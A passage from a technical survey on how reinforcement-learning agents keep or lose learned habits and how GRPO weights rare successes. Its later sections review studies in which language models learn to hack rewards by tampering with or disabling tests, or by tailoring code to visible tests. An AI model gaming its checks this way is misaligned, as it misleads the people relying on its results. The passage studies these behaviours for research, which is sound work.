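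The fruit gave a reward throughout these runs, so they show how a policy forms around a large reward, but not whether the agents would have kept eating the fruit after it stopped giving one.

### Removing the cause of a habit

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2027) includes an experiment that does stop the rewards. Prasad trained PPO agents in small grid worlds and changed one part of the objective to produce each of seven unwanted behaviors, which are named after psychiatric disorders as computational analogies. Prasad then continued training the most severely affected agents for a fixed period, with the change either kept or removed, using five agents in each group.

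| Behavior | What produced it | Measure | Cause kept | Cause removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Bonus for standing on a "drug" tile | Time on the tile | 68% | 0% |
| Checking | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Rate of checking | 23% | 0% |
| Mania | Penalty when threats are out of view | Episodes ending in death | 53% | 0% |
| Depression | Cost for each move forward | Share of forward moves | 0% | 20% |
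| Anxiety | Penalty when threats are in view | Choice of the risky goal | 0% | 20% |
| PTSD | Shock on the short route | Use of the short route | 0% | 20% |
| Impulsivity | Heavier discounting | Choice of the larger, later reward | 11% | 0% |

The first three behaviors disappeared, and Prasad reports that this happened as soon as the cause was removed. When a drug tile no longer gives reward but the goal still does, ordinary training draws the agent away from the tile. All three measures were then zero, as they were in agents that had never received the extra reward or penalty, so there was no lasting effect that these measures could detect.

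In the anxiety test, a valuable goal lay behind a corridor lined with lava, while a goal worth 15% as much was the same distance away and safe to reach. After the penalty was removed, the valuable goal was the better choice, but the agents rarely discovered this because they kept collecting the small reward. In the PTSD test, the long detour still led to the goal, so the agents had little reason to find out that the shock had stopped.

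Both averages were 20%, with a confidence interval of plus or minus 39 points. These figures would result if one of five agents recovered completely and the other four did not recover at all. The anxiety result is weaker than it looks, because agents of the same design that never received the penalty chose the risky goal only 53% of the time, and five agents are too few to tell 20% from 53%. The PTSD result is more convincing. Agents that never received the shock stayed an average of 2.2 squares from the shock tile, compared with 5.8 for the severely affected agents, which suggests that agents normally take the short route much more often.

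To get the agents to try the avoided route, Prasad penalized the safe one and gradually reduced that penalty to zero. Afterwards, the anxiety agents chose the risky goal 93% of the time and the PTSD agents took the short route 90% of the time. The confidence intervals match complete recovery in 14 of 15 anxiety agents and 9 of 10 PTSD agents. Unaffected agents chose the risky goal only 53% of the time, so this training taught the anxiety agents a better policy than ordinary training had. A reward for reaching the avoided route didn't work, because the agents never went there.

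*Impulsivity* reports an exception to the idea that habits built on reward fade easily. Its maze had a reward of 0.5 points nearby and a reward of 1 point farther away. Heavy discounting made the near reward more attractive, and the agents still took it every time after Prasad restored normal discounting. They kept receiving the near reward, so nothing prompted them to look farther.

Avoidance can fade without special training, as Walther and colleagues found in a maze with a shock zone. Their agents lost 20 points for entering the zone and learned to avoid it on about 80% of trials. After the punishment stopped, avoidance continued at first but was almost gone by the end of 300 trials. These agents made a random move 30% of the time, so they sometimes entered the zone by accident and found that it was safe. Agents that made far fewer random moves kept to the path they had learned during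 the punishment phase.

### A card that became good again

*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both halves of this asymmetry on a single option. The agent, SpireZero, learned to play *Slay the Spire 2* using PPO. In this card game, a player builds a deck while fighting a series of enemies, and one game takes several hundred decisions. The reward was 1 for winning, plus small bonuses for progress. SpireZero eventually won 73% of its games at the highest difficulty.

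During training, the game's developers released an update that weakened a card called *Forgotten Ritual*. The card had given the player energy, which is needed to play other cards, every time it was played, but after the update it did so only if the player had removed another card from the fight in the same turn. The win rate of one of the game's characters fell by 10 percentage points after the update, and restoring the card's old rule reversed the entire drop.

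Before the update, SpireZero took the card three out of four times it had the chance. After about 35 million more decisions, probably around 100,000 games, it took the card half as often, and it soon stopped taking it altogether. The agent recovered its win rate within three to five hours of training by relying on other cards.

Wang and colleagues then restored the card's original rule. The adapted agent declined the card all 156 times the game offered it. When training resumed, the agent kept declining it for roughly 200 million decisions. It took 400 to 500 million decisions for the agent to choose the card about half as often as it originally had, so recovery was more than ten times slower than abandonment. Recovery began only because the game occasionally put a copy of the card in the agent's hand during a fight, which let the agent use it without choosing it first.

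A second update strengthened 12 cards for another character. Eight of them were cards that SpireZero had almost never taken, and it still almost never took them after 300 million more decisions. Over the same period, it stopped taking several cards that the update had weakened.

Wang and colleagues helped an agent by supplying the missing experience. In half of its training games, they made it take cards from a related group whenever they were offered. They excluded these forced choices from the policy update, so training did not directly reinforce them. The agent still began to choose the cards on its own in the other games. It first adopted a card that works alone, then one that needs the first, and then one that needs both.

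### Early data used too often

Slow relearning could also mean that the network has lost some of its ability to learn. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing a network that had trained on 3.5 billion decisions with a fresh network trained to copy its behavior. Both adapted to the first update equally fast, which they attribute to SpireZero's unusually small learning steps. In an earlier agent, whose policy changed 30 to 40 times as much per step, nearly half the units had become inactive, and the network was far worse at learning new targets than an untrained one.

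In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) deliberately made an agent fail to learn. The agent used SAC, an actor-critic method with replay, to make a simulated four-legged robot run. It would normally make one update per step, but here it collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then returned to normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

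Nikishin and colleagues define *primacy bias* as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. The name comes from psychology, but unlike the outcome primacy in the two-button experiment, this bias results from the number of updates on the early data. Those 100 transitions came from a robot that had barely started learning, and they need not have included any high rewards.

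Another experiment tested whether a failing agent collects useless data. One agent made nine updates per step on the running task and performed poorly. A new, untrained agent with the same settings was given the first agent's stored experience, and it improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data, and its poor performance came from its networks.

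Another of their tests showed that having rare successes in memory doesn't guarantee that an agent will form a habit. The agent had to swing a pole upright, and about 2% of the attempts in its memory reached the goal, but it learned nothing useful from them. Its value estimates had collapsed because it had trained mostly on its own predictions, with too few rewards to correct them.

The remedy was to regularly reset some or all of the network's weights to new random values while keeping the stored experience. For SAC, this meant resetting the whole network every 200,000 steps. Performance dropped sharply after each reset, then recovered quickly, often to a higher level than before. The average score over the middle half of the results rose by 31% for SAC and 34% for a related method that learns from images. On 26 Atari games, resetting only the last layer of another agent raised its score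 by 26%. Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step, raising SAC's score by more than 100% at 32 updates per step. They helped little on tasks where the original agent already did well.

Emptying the memory at each reset made performance much worse. But a reset that keeps the memory is a poor way to remove a habit that came from a jackpot, because the new weights would train on the stored jackpot again.

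*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) later changed the explanation. It repeated the early-training experiment on a simpler task, with 1,000 transitions and between 25,000 and 100,000 updates. Many agents recovered, but they took longer when they had made more early updates. During those updates, the agents' value estimates had grown to extreme levels even for actions in the data, whereas ordinary overfitting would have made the estimates for those actions accurate.

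Hussing and colleagues argue that the growth starts when the agent overestimates the value of actions it has never tried, and that the Adam optimizer's running averages amplify it. The agent has to unlearn these huge values before it can make progress. Scaling the output of the value network's hidden layers to a fixed length prevented the growth, and agents with this change began learning immediately after 100,000 early updates. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a wider shift in explanations from early overfitting toward measurable causes such as inactive units and growing weights.

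None of these experiments withdrew a reward, so the damage is not residue in the strict sense. But it could prolong residue, because a network with extreme value estimates or many inactive units may also be slow to unlearn a habit that is no longer rewarded.

### Habits that depend on the usual path

A habit can also become unreliable while the reward stays the same. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. A colored signal at the start indicated which goal was correct. The reward was +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

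Once an agent has learned to take the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, it can choose the correct goal from its position and no longer needs to remember the signal's color. Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*, because the agent's own policy creates the correlation between position and correct goal. Relying on position fails if something moves the agent to the other path.

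They tested this with a patch of ice that made the agent slide between the paths. As PPO agents learned, their scores in the icy maze first rose along with their scores in the normal one. Once the agents settled on their preferred paths, their scores fell in the icy maze but stayed high in the normal one. The same happened in two other small mazes, with results averaged over ten runs.

DQN agents with a memory of 100,000 transitions kept doing well on the ice. Their memory still contained attempts from earlier in training, when the agents explored more, so replay can preserve useful variety as well as outdated rewards. Agents with room for only 10,000 transitions developed the bad habit unless they kept making a random move 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but random noise was not enough in another.

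Suau and colleagues tested the agents on the changed mazes but did not train them there. The results show a failure to generalize, but they don't show how long the habit would survive further learning. They also suggest that twin-run experiments should start some test episodes from unusual positions, because two copies may behave identically on their usual paths but differ when pushed off them.

### Do rewarded habits fade faster than avoidance?

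In the most direct comparisons, agents lost a learned preference more readily than a learned avoidance. Prasad's agents left the drug tile but mostly kept avoiding the short route, and SpireZero dropped a weakened card more than ten times as fast as it returned to a restored one. This fits the hot-stove argument that errors caused by good luck are corrected faster than errors caused by bad luck.

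The two-action policy-gradient model gives a rough idea of whether this is enough to explain SpireZero's delay. In it, the average change in an action's probability is proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)². Suppose the card's advantage is equally large whether the card is good or bad, and its probability takes 35 million decisions to fall from 75% to 37.5%. Then a card that has fallen to 1.2% needs about 450 million decisions to return to 37.5%. After the first 200 million, it has reached only 2.2%, so it would look almost unchanged.

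The starting value of 1.2% was fitted, and the copies that the game supplied helped the real recovery. The calculation still shows that a low chance of trying the card could by itself cause a tenfold delay, without damage to the network.

How long a learned behavior lasts depends more on what the agent experiences afterwards than on whether the original training used a reward or a penalty. The behavior that Prasad calls mania came from a penalty, but it led agents into lava and kept them from reaching the goal, so they soon learned to stop. Agents gradually stopped avoiding the shock zone because random moves kept taking them back there. The impulsive agents had learned to take a reward, and their habit lasted because that reward was good enough to keep them from trying the alternative.

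A rare high reward might leave a lasting habit in the same way. Suppose occasional high rewards draw an agent to an option that normally gives slightly less reward than the best one, and the agent stops trying the best option before learning its value. When the high rewards end, the worse option still gives a steady reward. The agent may correctly lower its estimate of that option and still stay with it, because it has no recent evidence that another option is better.

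## How language-model training weights a rare success

The slot-machine learner compared every reward with a fixed baseline. GRPO, a standard method for training language models to reason, instead compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question, so the weight of a success depends on how well those answers scored.

### From marks to advantages

For each question, the model writes a group of *G* answers, often 8 or 16. An automatic checker scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It applies the result, called the advantage, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. This makes tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely.

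If *k* of the *G* answers are right, the average is *k*/*G* and the standard deviation is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. The advantage of a right answer is therefore

(1 − *k*/*G*) ÷ (√(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*) = (*G* − *k*)/√(*k*(*G* − *k*)) = √((*G* − *k*)/*k*),

and the advantage of a wrong answer is −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). One right answer in 16 has an advantage of √15, or 3.87, while each of the 15 wrong ones has −0.26. One right answer in 64 has an advantage of 7.94. In an evenly split group, every right answer has an advantage of 1.

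Under GRPO, no answer's advantage can exceed √(*G* − 1), where *G* is the number of answers in the group. If one answer in 16 earned a reward of 5 million and the rest earned nothing, its advantage would be 3.87, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the reward. A lone success therefore has the same effect whether its reward is huge or ordinary. Pop-Art puts the same limit on a first nonzero reward when its β is 1/16.

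The limit also makes the advantage understate how rare a success was. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, an advantage based on that rate would be √99, or 9.95. But a group of 16 that contains a success has an average reward of at least 1/16, so the advantage is at most 3.87. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that advantage estimates are biased when training keeps only groups with mixed results, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

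### More per answer, less in total

In a group of *G* answers, the *k* right answers have a total weight of √(*k*(*G* − *k*)), which is the advantage of each one multiplied by *k*. The wrong answers have the same total with the opposite sign. In a group of 16, a single right answer has a total weight of 3.87, while eight right answers have a total of 8. The table also shows the values when training subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

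| Right answers in 16 | Advantage of each | Total | Advantage of each, no division | Total, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 5.29 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 6.93 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 3.87 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the first update from a question equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast between its right and wrong answers. For a given contrast, the update is therefore largest when the answers are evenly split. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO put the most emphasis on questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, but this is true of individual answers and not of the question as a whole.

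A lone success counts for less in a larger group. Its advantage rises from 3.87 to 7.94 when the group grows from 16 answers to 64, but GRPO averages over the group, so its contribution falls from 0.24 to 0.12. However, a larger group is more likely to contain a success. If the model is right with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one success in a group of *G* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*. At *p* = 1%, that is 15% with 16 answers and 47% with 64. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* that the real chance is lower, because a model's answers to one question tend to fail in similar ways.

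A model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups would be like this with eight answers per problem. They based the estimate on the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on 215,608 mathematics problems. The share can also grow as a model improves. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which fewer than 40% of questions still produced mixed results late in training.

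### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues against dividing by the standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the average reward, so a right answer has an advantage of 1 − *k*/*G* when *k* of the *G* answers are right. In a group of 16 answers, a single right answer gets 23% of the total weight that eight right answers would get under Dr. GRPO, compared with 48% under GRPO.

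Dr. GRPO also drops a division by the length of each answer. With that division, each token of a 50-token lucky guess gets ten times as much weight in the update as each token of a 500-token worked solution with the same advantage. This could matter for rare successes, since a guess is often shorter than a derivation.

In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards helped with hard questions. The simulation had 6,000 artificial questions, each with one trainable number that set the chance of a right answer. After 150 steps, the questions that started in the hardest quarter had an average success rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Part of this gap may exist because Dr. GRPO learns more slowly in general. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards never exceeds one half, so omitting the division at least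 halves every update unless the learning rate goes up.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a reason to keep dividing by the standard deviation. In their analysis, the objective for a question curves gently when the model almost always gets it right or almost always gets it wrong, so the larger step that the division provides is safe. In their experiments on mathematics problems, the division improved results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they found no statistically significant difference at 7 billion.

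### Limits on a single update

GRPO clips probability ratios the same way PPO does, so the limit has no effect on the first step after sampling. The limit usually applies to each token separately, so with a limit of 1.2, a ten-token answer could become 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely without any token exceeding the limit.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open mathematics model, and found that easy questions soon stopped producing useful updates, while performance on hard ones improved slowly. They attribute the slow progress to the model rarely finding right answers to hard questions and to clipping, which limits how much it can learn from each one it finds.

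Many versions of GRPO also include a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the penalty subtracts β(1 − *u*) from a token's advantage, where *u* is the token's probability in the reference model divided by its current probability. For a token that has become more likely, this is at most β. With β at 0.02, a typical value, the penalty is at least 190 times smaller than the advantage from one success in 16, so it does little to limit that update, although it may reduce the effect over many later steps. Liu and colleagues omit the penalty, as do Zhou and colleagues in their own method.

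### Why one success is a noisy guide

Making an answer more likely means changing the weights in a direction specific to that answer. For a right answer, this change reinforces both whatever made the answer right and incidental choices of wording, layout and approach. Averaging the changes over several right answers cancels many of the incidental effects, but this can't happen when only one answer is right.

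Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, work this out in an appendix. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the expected directions for right and wrong answers, and let *V*₁ and *V*₀ be the variances around them. The squared ratio of signal to noise in the update from one group is

|μ₁ − μ₀|² / (*V*₁/*k* + *V*₀/(*G* − *k*)).

If the two variances are equal, the denominator for a group of 16 is 1.07*V* with one success and 0.25*V* with eight, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about half as large with one success as with eight. Li and colleagues say that the ratio improves as successes become more common, holding the other terms fixed. With equal variances, however, it peaks at an even split and then falls, because one failure in the group gives the same denominator as one success.

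Dividing by the standard deviation scales the signal and the noise equally, so it does not appear in this formula. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, therefore makes the update from a lone success smaller relative to other updates, but no more accurate. Clipping and the KL penalty do not add more successes to learn from either. Using many questions in a batch averages out some of the noise, but incidental features of a single answer still affect the update.

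Li and colleagues faced this problem when they trained models to recover from errors planted in their reasoning, because early recoveries were rare. They made successes more common by also training each model to imitate short corrections it had written when shown the error. On school mathematics problems with planted errors, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B initially answered 12.4% correctly. Training on right-or-wrong rewards alone raised this to 34.4%, and adding the imitation raised it to 95.6%. The corrections also taught the model what a recovery looks like, so the gain does not measure the effect of the noise alone.

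### Rare proofs that training neglected

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that GRPO is poor at picking up rare successes, even though the large advantage per answer suggests it should be good at this. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The model went through a set of about 9,600 theorems once, making 32 attempts at each.

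After training, the model was much better than the starting model at proving a theorem in one attempt, or in up to 16, but worse when both had hundreds of attempts. For 800 of the training theorems, Andre He and colleagues then ranked the attempts at each theorem by their probability under the starting model. Correct proofs that were already likely had usually become more likely by the end of training, but the rarest correct proofs almost never had.

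The objective gives every correct proof in a group the same advantage, so it does not favor likely proofs. He et al. suspect the optimizer, and they saw the same pattern in a small artificial task with 128 actions. Raising the KL penalty from 0.02 to 0.10 stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but did not make the rare proofs more likely.

Two changes helped. The first reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to about a quarter if the model already gave it a high probability. The second made several passes over each batch, so that likely proofs reached the clipping limit first and later steps mostly reinforced the rare ones. With ordinary GRPO, the model solved 7,860 theorems during its single pass through them, compared with 7,707 for the untrained model. With both changes and the higher KL penalty, the total was 8,065.

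### One question, rewarded many times

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that very little reward is enough to improve a model. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 questions, including that one, gave the same score.

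Training on a single question can still produce many rewards. Each training step used 128 copies of the question with eight answers to each, or 1,024 answers in total. Another question that worked well on its own asked for a wind speed, and the answer key gave 12.8 as correct, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model gave 12.8 in 6.3% of its answers and 12.7 in 57.8%. At that rate, the first step would contain about 64 rewarded answers. Through repeated rewards, the model came to give 12.8 almost every time before step 100, by which point it had written about 100,000 answers.

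The improvement on other problems continued after that, but much of it may have little to do with the reward. Liu and colleagues found that the same untrained model scored 33.0% on MATH500 with its usual prompt format and 61.8% when given only the question. Wang and colleagues raised the score by 27.4 points using only a term that encourages varied output, with no reward for right answers. They acknowledge that learning the expected format explains much of the gain from some questions, but argue that the model learned more than the format from others, including the wind-speed question.

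Training on a single question raised the score by about 30 points or more, except with two questions on which the model rarely earned a reward. A later study, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics question also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. Both studies concern how far the effects of repeated reward spread, and neither withdrew the reward.

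### Leaving out familiar successes

If ordinary training reinforces familiar successes too much, leaving some of them out should help. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sizes of Qwen3 in *GRPODropout*. Before each update, their method removes some of the correct answers that the model was already likely to produce. It shares an aim with Osband's delight rule, which gives unlikely successes more weight.

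| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GRPODropout |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| 4 billion | 63.0% | 65.9% |
| 8 billion | 66.3% | 67.3% |

The scores are averages over ten tests, mostly in mathematics, and the mean gain is 1.55 points. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the method removed about one answer in eight from groups with mixed results. The share of competition questions that this model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 63.5% to 75.2%, which fits the finding that ordinary GRPO neglects less likely solutions. But KL-Cov, which penalizes changes to selected tokens, scored slightly higher than this method at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

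Removing correct answers also unbalances the update. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and have an advantage of +1 each, while the other four have −1 each. If one correct answer is removed, the remaining advantages add up to −1, and the update on balance moves probability from the answers in the group to unchecked answers outside it. Deng and colleagues fix this by subtracting a new average, weighted by how likely each answer was. Subtracting a simple average would raise the advantage of each remaining correct answer from 1 to 1.14. Without any correction, training collapsed and the 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell to 16.0%.

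### A rare success in later training

None of these studies follows a single rare success through later training. The comparison by He and colleagues comes closest, because the model trained on each theorem only once before moving on to others. By the end, the rarest correct proofs were seldom more likely than before training. But the study didn't measure their likelihood just after each update, so these proofs may have become more likely and then faded, or may never have become more likely. The study also had no control copy, and similar proofs continued to earn rewards.

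The formulas suggest when a habit would fade. Suppose a model uses a trick in half of its answers to a question, and the checker then stops accepting it. If the other half of the answers are right, each answer that uses the trick has an advantage of −1, so the trick becomes less common. If the other answers are all wrong, every mark is zero and so is every advantage. GRPO would then do nothing to discourage the trick, whereas the slot-machine learner became less likely to choose arm 2 after every losing pull. Only a KL penalty or training on other questions could make the trick less common.

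Training two copies of the same model could test whether a single success has a lasting effect. When a group of answers to a question contains exactly one success, the experimenter would mark it right for one copy and wrong for the other, so the second copy would get no reward-based update from that question. If the checker marked the same behavior wrong in both copies from then on, any lasting difference in how often they used it would come from that one success.

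## Rarely sampled exploits that spread in language models

A language model can earn reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Suppose engineers reward a model for code that passes a set of tests, but a flaw lets some code pass without solving the problem. At first, the model may find this exploit only once in a thousand answers. But on a problem it can't yet solve, that one answer earns the full reward while all the others earn nothing.

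Unlike arm 2 of the slot machine, an exploit earns a reward nearly every time the model tries it, so further tries strengthen it. The same exploit can also work on many problems, whereas a correct solution to one problem rarely solves another. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding the exploit on different problems changes those weights in much the same direction.

Correct answers to the same problem reduce how strongly training reinforces an exploit. In a group of 16, the exploit's GRPO advantage is 3.87 if it is the only rewarded answer and 0.88 if eight other answers are correct. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which examines models graded by other language models, notes that on hard prompts an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group.

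### A slow start and a sudden rise

The two-action learner from the policy-gradient calculation shows how such an exploit would spread. Suppose every answer either uses the exploit and earns the reward, or earns nothing. The learner uses GRPO's advantages with groups of 16, and each training step applies the average update to the policy. The table breaks down the steps the learner needs to go from using the exploit in 0.1% of answers to using it in 50%.

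| Answers that use the exploit | Share of the steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 88% |
| 1% to 10% | 10% |
| 10% to 50% | 2% |

When 0.1% of answers contain an exploit, only 1.6% of groups include one, so the learner learns nothing from most groups. The hacking rate would barely change for most of the run, and then the exploit would suddenly take over. With 64 answers per group, the first stage takes about half as many steps, because the learner finds the exploit about four times as often and each find counts about half as much.

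In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how the timing varies in real training. They recorded 325 runs of two small Qwen3 models on programming problems, with more than 19.3 million rollouts in total. The runs covered 33 training recipes, each a combination of starting model, problem order and settings such as the learning rate. The flaw let the model tamper with the tests in 305 runs, and in the other 20 it rewarded code that passed only the examples shown in the prompt.

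They define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. For the test-tampering flaw, the rollouts counted as hacks include failed attempts and working solutions that come with weakened tests, so the count measures how common the behavior is rather than how much undeserved reward it earns.

The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. A model that hacked more before training could take much longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. The starting rate determines the average timing in the two-action calculation only because nothing else varies. In the real runs, the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem changed the onset even when the starting model was the same.

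Onset came earlier with more answers per problem, as the calculation predicts. Part of this effect may arise because onset is measured in steps, and a step with 64 answers per problem contains four times as many answers as a step with 16. Training on easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that, with this order, the model has already found the exploit when it reaches the hard problems, where few correct answers compete with it.

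The onset of hacking also varied between runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median onset of five more runs of the same recipe, the error averaged 23.5% and reached 44.5% for the recipe that put the most hack-prone problems last. A recipe fixes the order of the problems, so much of this variation probably comes from which answers the model happens to sample. A few exploits sampled by chance early in a run may therefore change when hacking takes over, although the study did not isolate their effect.

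### Predicting the onset

SimHack is a simulator with no language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it samples answers from those probabilities and gives them advantages like GRPO's. It then adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those it did not sample, so a rewarded hack on one problem can raise the hacking rate on others.

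Deng and colleagues fitted the strength of these effects to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then simulated eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model, 100 times each, using only that model's answers from before training. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error of a prediction from five real runs. The simulator also ranked the recipes by onset better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for the five-run prediction.

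One of the eight recipes makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both had exactly zero error on it, probably because most of its runs never reached the onset and were counted as reaching it at the final step. Over the other seven recipes, the average error was 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs. The simulator's advantage also nearly disappeared for unusually early onsets, which matter most to an engineer deciding how long a run is safe.

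The simulator was still accurate enough to be useful. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four problem orders, and in real training the onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders. The simulator also identified the problems where a rewarded hack most increased hacking on other problems. For the flaw involving visible examples, these problems tended to produce blatant shortcuts. Such answers were at first much rarer than ordinary faulty code that happened to pass the examples, but they came to dominate training.

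### How often an exploit pays

A model's initial behavior predicts which flaw it will exploit better than it predicts when. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* gives each possible exploit an *exposure* score before training, based on how often the model produces it and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Over 24 runs, an exploit the model later used had a higher score than one it did not use in about 97% of comparisons. The figure was 94% using the judge's error rate alone and 85% using only how often the model initially produced the exploit.

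A model can also attempt an exploit often from the start but rarely produce a version that earns reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small open models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems with editable tests. The models tampered with the tests in many answers from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because their code could not pass even the models' own tests. Over the first ten steps or so, the models shifted toward solving the problems properly. After about step 25, they returned to tampering, this time using a method that worked, and it soon dominated. All five runs of each model followed this pattern.

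Hacking seems to have returned because the models earned little reward from correct solutions. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them properly and never went back to hacking, although Llama-3.2-3B did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and hacking returned sooner in both models when the limit was lower.

### Bad examples before reinforcement learning

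A model can also learn an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the solution and the program that checked it, and they earned the reward if the check passed. The researchers separately tested whether the arithmetic was right, but did not use the result in the reward.

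The researchers first trained eight open models directly with reinforcement learning. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train those six to imitate 15,599 example answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. About 1.2% of the examples, or roughly 190, contained a cheat that passed the check.

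After this fine-tuning, the models' hacking rates were still close to zero, but during reinforcement learning the rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 85.0% when it sampled at the standard temperature of 1.

Exploit rates that look like zero can differ greatly. The reinforcement learning used at most 4,000 problems, with five passes and eight answers to each, for a total of up to 160,000 answers. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear in that many answers, but one with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear up to about 16 times, even if training never made it more common. The examples may have mattered mainly because they made the exploit likely enough to appear during training.

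The best evidence that the cheating examples mattered comes from a run in which Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model got about 78% of the arithmetic right. This resembles a twin run, except that the copies differed in the examples they imitated rather than in the rewards available to them, and reinforcement learning then magnified that difference.

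Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked despite seeing the same examples, and the hacking rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To find out whether such models had seen too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues made smaller sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and tested three small models.

| Model | Final hacking rate, 5% cheats | Final hacking rate, 10% or 20% cheats |
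|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45% to 52% |

In all three models, hacking started latest when 5% of the examples were cheats. For Llama-3.2-3B, 100 cheats among 2,000 examples led to far more hacking than 190 among 15,599, so the absolute number of cheats cannot explain the difference. Khalifa and colleagues attribute it to the proportion of cheats. However, the smaller sets also gave the model less practice at solving the problems, which could have made rewards for honest solutions rarer.

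Examples of honest work may even have limited hacking in one model. Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 60% of its answers after reinforcement learning alone, but when it first imitated a set of examples with 5% cheats, its hacking rate leveled off at about 19%.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, left the check in place and changed the problem into one it could solve.

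### Hacking on other tasks and under other instructions

Khalifa and colleagues also tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated had risen from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On harder problems, the rates were 14% and 10%. Another language model identified the cheating, in moderate to substantial agreement with human reviewers. The models mostly tailored their code to the visible tests, which is a different exploit from disabling a check, so they had apparently learned something more general than one exploit.

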